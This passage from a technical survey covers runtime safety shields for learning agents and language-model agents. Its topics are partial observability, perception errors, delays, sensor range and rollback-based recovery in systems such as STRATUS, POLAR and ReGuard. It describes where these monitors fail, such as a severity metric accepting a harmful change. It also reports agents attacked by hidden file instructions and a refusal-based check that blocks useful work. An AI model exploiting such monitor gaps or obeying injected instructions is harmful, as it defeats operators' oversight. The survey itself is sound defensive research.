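Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined this kind of shield with deep reinforcement learning. Their shield tracks the set of possible states and allows only actions after which some policy can still avoid every bad state. It needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. For avoiding bad states, the model may even include transitions that never happen, as long as it leaves out none that do. (One sentence in the paper has this condition the wrong way round, but the formal definition is right.)

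They tested it on six grid tasks, with 5,000 training episodes each. With one standard learning algorithm, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes, and shielded agents never broke it. Giving an agent the set of states it might be in, without the shield, did not make it safe, because the set does not show what its next action may lead to. In one task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the set grew too large, the shield blocked the risky moves, and the agent scanned, which shrank the set.

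Switching the shield off after 1,000 episodes led to 1,867 violations when done suddenly and 27 when done gradually. So the agents had learned a good deal from the shield, but not enough to stay safe without it.

The main obstacle is the number of sets of states. A system with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets, which is over a billion for 30 states, though many of them may never occur. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the map into regions, compute a shield for each and allow only the actions that every relevant shield allows. For a maze with 101 states, this cut the computation from 598 seconds to 55. With 401 states, the undivided computation ran out of time, and the divided one took 27 minutes. They report handling environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods can, but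 in the cases where their table gives sizes, the largest gain over an undivided shield is about fivefold.

Their theorem for avoiding bad states is also weaker than it looks, because it proves that no allowed action leads to a bad state but not that there is always an allowed action. If the agent may be in either of two regions, and one shield allows only "left" while the other allows only "right", the agent has no allowed action. As in the level-crossing problem, this does no harm if the agent can wait, but it does harm a moving car.

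### When a network misreads the camera

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. A neural network that estimates position from camera images can make almost any mistake. If every mistake is possible, the set of possible states may be so large that no action is safe in all of them.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested the set-based shield of Carr and colleagues on a taxiing aircraft that must follow the centre line of a runway. The shield blocked nearly every run from the first step, because the possible states required conflicting actions. It treats a state with a probability of one in 10,000 the same as one with a probability of a half.

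Scarbro and Mangal therefore estimate the network's error rates from labelled images, with a confidence interval for each. Their shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β for all error rates within those intervals. If an acceptable action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, this bound is 36 percent over 20 steps and 0.6 percent over 100, so it does not guarantee permanent safety.

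The shield's results were also modest. At its safest setting, it let the aircraft leave the safe region in 25.5 percent of 20-step runs and blocked every action at some point in another 21.5 percent. A simpler shield that treated the estimated error rates as exact let the aircraft leave the safe region in 35.5 percent of runs and blocked every action at some point in 15.5 percent.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead has the network output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own on the conformal method's perception data. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent, while theirs failed in 32 percent and got stuck in 46 percent. Whether getting stuck counts as safe depends on whether the machine can stop.

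### Old observations and late commands

If the dynamics are deterministic, the shield can easily correct for a delay in observing the machine itself. It can simulate the actions it has sent since the measurement and start its check from the resulting state. In the opening example, it would subtract the 10 metres the car had covered. A command that takes half a second to reach the brakes needs the same correction, because the shield has to check the state the car will be in when the brakes respond.

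Delay is harder to handle when other agents are present, because the shield does not know what they have done since the last observation. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) computes shields for a known maximum delay. The shield uses the last observed state and its own pending actions to work out every state the system could now be in, and allows only actions that are safe in all of those states. If a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step and the observation is three steps old, the pedestrian may be anywhere within 3 metres of the observed position.

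In a driving simulator, these shields prevented every collision in tests with a reckless driver at a junction and at a pedestrian crossing. The pedestrian runs occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action, but none broke the safety rule. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute these states to rounding in the model. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

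They measured the loss in performance on a grid where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it, averaging over 100 runs of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) returns to these shields and defines a state's controllability as the largest delay under which the state still counts as safe. In the 2023 tests, choosing replacement actions for high controllability gave much the same results as choosing them for distance from danger, which takes less computation.

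### How far the sensor can see

Suppose a fallen tree lies across the road, and the car's sensor first detects it 30 metres ahead. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. The state became unrecoverable when the car came within 40 metres of the tree, but the shield could not detect this because its model did not include the tree.

The remedy is to limit the speed in advance. Let R be the sensing range, a the braking deceleration and τ the delay between the moment an obstacle comes within range and the moment the brakes respond. The car covers vτ during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it can stop for any stationary obstacle if

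v²/(2a) + vτ ≤ R

with a little to spare if touching the obstacle counts as a collision. Solving for v gives the speed limit

v ≤ √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

For the car, with a = 5 m/s², the limits are as follows.

| Sensing range | No delay | Delay 0.5 s | Delay 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 10.0 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 25 m | 15.8 m/s | 13.5 m/s | 11.6 m/s |
| 50 m | 22.4 m/s | 20.0 m/s | 17.9 m/s |
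| 100 m | 31.6 m/s | 29.2 m/s | 27.0 m/s |

The delay has to include a full sensing interval, because an obstacle may come within range just after a measurement. A shield can enforce the limit by treating all unobserved space as a wall. The backup can then always stop within space the sensor has found clear, and the usual induction applies.

R must be the distance at which the sensor never misses an obstacle, which may be much shorter than the distance at which it usually detects one. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses this guaranteed distance and assumes that an obstacle lies just beyond it. *Safe Trajectory Synthesis for Autonomous Driving in Unforeseen Environments* (2017) had already tied the required sensor range to top speed, planning time and braking time.

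*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) presents a guard for learned driving systems that converts the distance d to a hazard into a maximum speed v using v² = 2ad. This formula omits the delay term, so the buffer in d has to cover the distance travelled during the delay. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay requires 10 metres of buffer.

Buildings and parked vehicles can reduce a sensor's range far below its range on an open road. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) calculates the safe speed for passing 1 metre from a large parked vehicle when someone might step out from behind it. With a reaction time of 1 second, the safe speed briefly falls below 1 m/s. Few drivers would accept that, so in practice designers also make assumptions about what hidden people will do.

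The formula covers only stationary obstacles. If a car travelling at 20 m/s takes 4.5 seconds to react and stop, an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s increases the required range from 50 to 95 metres. The obstacle may still hit the car after the car has stopped. Robots that negotiate who goes first also need time to do so. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) proves, under its assumptions about motion and sensing errors, that a finite range is enough for both negotiating and giving way.

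A drone can dodge instead of stopping. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, derive the limit

drone speed ≤ (R − r)/(reaction time + dodging time) − obstacle speed

where r is the smallest permitted distance between the centres of the drone and the obstacle. Their drone took about 0.075 seconds to react and 0.33 seconds to dodge. With a range of 8 metres and r = 0.8 metres, it could cope with a closing speed of 17.8 m/s, so a ball coming at 10 m/s would leave the drone a limit of 7.8 m/s. Eliminating the 14 milliseconds of radar processing would add only about 0.6 m/s. A longer range or a more agile drone would help more. The drone dodged thrown balls in all 59 test manoeuvres, a record that is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5 percent.

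### Between one check and the next

Even a shield with perfect and immediate observations checks the state only at certain instants. Bastani's proof, the MAMPS proof, and the proof by Kim and colleagues for mixed robot teams cover only those instants. The proofs for gatekeeper and backup barrier functions are in continuous time, but a program that tests finitely many points along a path can still miss a violation between them.

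The junction model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues can miss a violation that happens between time steps. The model moves in half-second steps and counts a state as unsafe if both cars are equally far from the crossing point. Suppose one car is 12 metres away at 20 m/s and the other is 10 metres away at 12 m/s. One step later, they are 2 and 4 metres away. Neither state is unsafe by this rule, but both cars were 7 metres away halfway through the step, which the model as printed does not detect.

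A shield can keep robots safe between checks by adding a margin to the separation it requires. Let V be the top speed and Δt the time between checks. Every moment is within Δt/2 of a check, so each robot is within VΔt/2 of its position at that check, and the distance between two robots can be at most VΔt smaller than at that check. If the robots must always stay at least D apart, the shield should require a separation of at least D + VΔt at every check, including in every state it simulates. For a fixed obstacle, a margin of VΔt/2 is enough.

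Kim and colleagues' simulated robots have a top speed of 1 m/s and update every 0.05 seconds, so they would need a margin of about 5 centimetres, or slightly more for robots whose reference point swings outwards as they turn. Cars moving at 20 m/s with half-second steps would need 10 metres, which would block much ordinary driving. The shield can reduce this to 1 metre without choosing actions more often by simulating ten points within each step instead of one, but this takes about ten times as much simulation.

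Mandaokar and Rinner found a related mistake in an older speed limit for drones. The limit allowed the drone to finish its dodge just as the obstacle arrived, but by then the obstacle has come closer than r. With a sensor range of 2 metres, a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s² and r = 0.8 metres, the older formula permits 3.44 m/s. At that speed, the drone has to start dodging 2.23 metres from the obstacle, before its sensor can detect it.

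## Recoverable states for software and language-model agents

An engineer who breaks a web service with a bad setting can often restore the old setting within minutes. Agents built on large language models now make many such changes themselves, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Some shields for these agents return to an earlier state as a backup policy, which no vehicle can do after a crash. Others refuse or delay risky commands, halt the agent, or replace its output with a learned alternative.

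### Undo as the backup policy

In a cluster of servers that runs an online shop, the state consists of the settings, the stored data and the condition of each machine. The safe set contains the states that meet a specification of health, such as "customers' requests succeed and no alarm is active". The backup policy is rollback, or undo, which reverses recent commands, starting with the latest. The terminal set contains the saved state, or checkpoint, that rollback restores. A state is recoverable if rollback still works from it.

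If commands can be reliably undone, a shield can test a command by running it, without having to predict its effects. However, the system may pass through unsafe states before the command is undone, which the earlier definition of recoverability ruled out. For example, rolling back a shop's settings does not recover the orders it lost before the rollback.

### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a team of language-model agents that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third carries out repairs and a fourth undoes repairs that go wrong. The team measures the severity of a failure as

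μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

where the weights are positive. If the whole system is down, μ is infinite.

Before each repair, STRATUS records the state. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one example, moving work off a server raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the rollback returns it to 15.

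The safety condition, called Transactional Non-Regression, is that the severity between repairs never exceeds its value when STRATUS detected the failure. The proof is by induction, like the one for a shield. Reading the system's state changes nothing, a repair that STRATUS keeps does not raise the severity, and a repair that it rejects leaves the system as it was. As with a shield, the guarantee does not depend on how good the language model is.

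This condition is weaker than safety in the earlier sense because a system that starts out broken may stay broken forever. It also covers only what the severity formula counts. If an agent clears an alert about refused connections by opening the customer database to the whole internet, the severity falls and STRATUS keeps the change.

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the recorded state exactly, and that repairs have a limited length. STRATUS uses a lock to enforce the first assumption and a counter to enforce the third. To support undo, it keeps a stack of the changes it has made and rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains a practical challenge and that their rules may miss some destructive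 commands. Undo must also work after a total crash, when the software that performs it may also be down.

### Changes from elsewhere

The lock restricts only STRATUS's own agents, and the method has no other way to handle concurrent changes. The proof also assumes the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading from it. In a real cluster, a disk may fail during the diagnosis and push the severity above its starting value, even though no agent made a mistake. The theorem therefore makes most sense as a limit on harm from the agents' own repairs.

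Outside events can undermine even that reading. Suppose all alerts count equally, and a bad repair causes two new alerts while an unrelated fault clears up, which removes three. The total falls by one, so STRATUS keeps the bad repair.

Rollback can also destroy other people's work. *Can You Undo It* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this on small text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then changed. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later changes. A program that merged the versions kept later changes to a different paragraph, but did not try to resolve overlapping ones. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so the recovery would have looked perfect when compared with the checkpoint.

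### What undo added in the benchmarks

On AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures, STRATUS with GPT-4o fixed 9 of 13 problems, and the best rival agent fixed 6. When Chen and colleagues let STRATUS retry without undoing its failed attempts, it fixed 3, and with a single attempt it fixed 2. Undo helped because it removed the changes left by each failed attempt, so the next one started from the original failure.

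On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS fixed 9 of 18 problems (50 percent), while the rival agent succeeded 9 percent of the time. But in eight problems, STRATUS only had to restart the failing programs, because restarting removed the artificial fault. Chen and colleagues note that restarting may not fix real faults.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on STRATUS, tested it in *SREGym* on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. STRATUS fixed the failure in 78.5 percent of runs, the highest rate of any agent tested, which they attribute to undo and retry. Claude Code, a general coding agent using the same model, reached 75.6 percent. When brief, unrelated disturbances occurred during the runs, STRATUS fell to 61.1 percent, while Claude Code stayed at about 76 percent. Clark and colleagues found that such disturbances mislead agents about the cause of a failure.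 The disturbances may also distort STRATUS's before-and-after comparison, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The theorem concerns how often an agent leaves a system worse than it found it, but these success rates measure only how often an agent repaired one.

### Actions that nothing can undo

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the old state in full, the agent must be able to write it back on its own, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A sent message or a leaked password fails the last requirement. Changing the password limits further damage, but anyone who has already used it to copy files still has them.

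Such actions are common. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software. They judged that calls to 203 of these tools leave something to undo, and they put 115 of the 203 in the least recoverable class. The labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the 148 he rated.

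For these actions, a shield has to allow or block the call before it runs. One option is to refuse any call that has no known inverse. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hand-written table of how each tool's effects can be reversed. The program searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one and scores the sequence by its least reversible step. It blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8. This is the closest software counterpart to checking recoverability, but the program does not simulate the state after the call, and Kang and colleagues describe the inverse as a hypothesis, not a proof.

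The check also blocks useful work. In simulated customer service, it raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject. On retail tasks, it cut the strongest model's score from 0.38 to 0.17. Customers often ask for changes that are hard to reverse, so refusing these requests probably explains some of the loss. The scores do not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

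Another option is to delay actions that cannot be undone. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Their software makes the bookings at once, because it can cancel them, but holds the email until the whole task is ready to finalize. It also waits until no earlier work on the same bookings is outstanding, which deals with concurrent changes more directly than STRATUS's lock does. In a test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. The method depends on the tools being labelled correctly. It also cannot ensure that two irreversible actions succeed or fail together, since the second may fail after the first has been carried out.

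A shield can also limit the risk of irreversible harm. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat such harm as a state the system can never leave. They describe the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files, and estimate from logs how each tool call changes these facts. Like the robust shields described earlier, theirs uses the worst probabilities that are plausible given the data. It guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the risk over a task of limited length stays below a chosen bound, whichever language model proposes the calls.

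In Baheri and Wei's file-system test, the logs contained no accidents. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as exact therefore certified zero risk, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Their shield instead assumes that an untried call may have any of its listed outcomes. Seven agents, some under attack from instructions hidden in a file, ran 1,050 episodes with this shield without an unsafe outcome. Without it, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7 percent of episodes. One small model completed 38.7 percent of tasks with the shield and 3.3 percent without it, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

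The guarantee assumes that the agent can always halt and hand over to a human, and that halting is safe. This is reasonable for an agent tidying files, but less so for one that is halfway through moving records from one database to another.

### When the agent cannot tell what it has done

Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 and the connection drops before the reply arrives, so the agent doesn't know whether the payment went through. Trying again would charge the customer twice if it did, and a refund would give away $1,200 if it didn't. As with the car that could not tell how far away the level crossing was, the right action depends on the true state.

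Here, however, engineers can create an action that is right in both states. The agent attaches a unique key to the payment, and a server that has already processed that key ignores the repeat. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models. Agents that retried a subscription payment without a key charged twice in 60 percent of trials, while agents that used keys never did. Keys did not help when the server ignored them. Across all tasks and recovery methods, the agents succeeded in 83.5 percent of fault-free trials, but recovered from a lost reply in only 46.7 percent of the trials they could otherwise complete.

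Restoring the agent's own memory can cause the same problem. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that language-model agents make different calls after such a restore, so software that looks for duplicates misses the repeats. Bastani's shield could rely on a fixed backup policy to repeat its simulated actions exactly, but a language model cannot be relied on to do so. STRATUS avoids this problem by having its undo agent work through the stack mechanically.

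### Learning to recover

Many safeguards for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that a model steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by refusing to act. Their safeguard, ReGuard, therefore replaces a dangerous output with a better one.

They define failure by its results in the world, not by the wording of the output. A margin function gives the distance to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a state is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. With exact values and correct observations, filtering actions by value would give the perfect filter described earlier, and its guarantee would be permanent.

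ReGuard only estimates the values. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulators to train a small language model, which read a text description of the situation. The model learned both the values and a fallback policy. They tested it on three tasks.

- **Driving.** The model chose to steer left, right or straight ahead among obstacles. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A version that received the true state failed in 13.2 percent.
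- **Shopping.** The model had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.
- **Advice to a driver.** Another language model played the driver. ReGuard's advice cut failures from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent when the driver heeded only urgent warnings. ReGuard's prompt included the correct manoeuvre, so this tested its power to persuade more than its judgement.

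The errors in ReGuard's learned values have no guaranteed bound, and some are dangerous. In the driving test, its monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions from which its own fallback then failed, and approved the rest. Bastani's shield simulated its learned recovery policy before relying on it, but ReGuard has no such check and no terminal set.

The training formula can produce this kind of error even without mistakes in learning, because its discount factor γ gives later failures less weight. Suppose an action makes a crash k steps later unavoidable, and the margin is 10 until the crash and −1 from then on. The formula gives this action a value of 10 − 11γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the value is positive once k reaches 10, so a filter that accepts positive values would allow the action. A γ closer to 1 lets the filter detect crashes further ahead, but any γ below 1 leaves some too distant to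 detect.

### Three kinds of evidence

In their survey of learned world models, Wang and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees within a simplified model, guarantees that are robust to limited disturbances, and evidence from hardware experiments. They argue that these should not all be called "safe" without qualification. STRATUS's theorem is a formal guarantee within a model where undo is exact and nothing else changes. Baheri and Wei's bound is also formal within a model, and it allows for errors in its estimated probabilities. The only evidence for ReGuard comes from experiments in simulators.

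The table applies the six premises of the original guarantee to these systems.

| Premise | STRATUS | Baheri and Wei's shield | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable start | By construction: rollback returns to the start | Assumed: the agent can halt | Estimated |
| Somewhere to stay forever | Assumed: the restored system does not get worse | Assumed: halting is safe | Missing |
| Deterministic dynamics | Needed only for undo | Not needed | Not needed for its estimates |
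| Accurate model | Needed only for undo | Outcomes listed by hand, probabilities estimated | Learned in a simulator |
| Correct observations | Assumed for the severity measure | Assumed for the yes-or-no facts | Missing: learned from text descriptions |
| Timely action | Limit on commands, not on time | By construction if the system waits for each call | No guarantee |

These entries can change when the software does. Baheri and Wei's certificate remains valid when the language model is replaced, but not when the tools' behaviour, the agent's permissions or the definition of harm changes.
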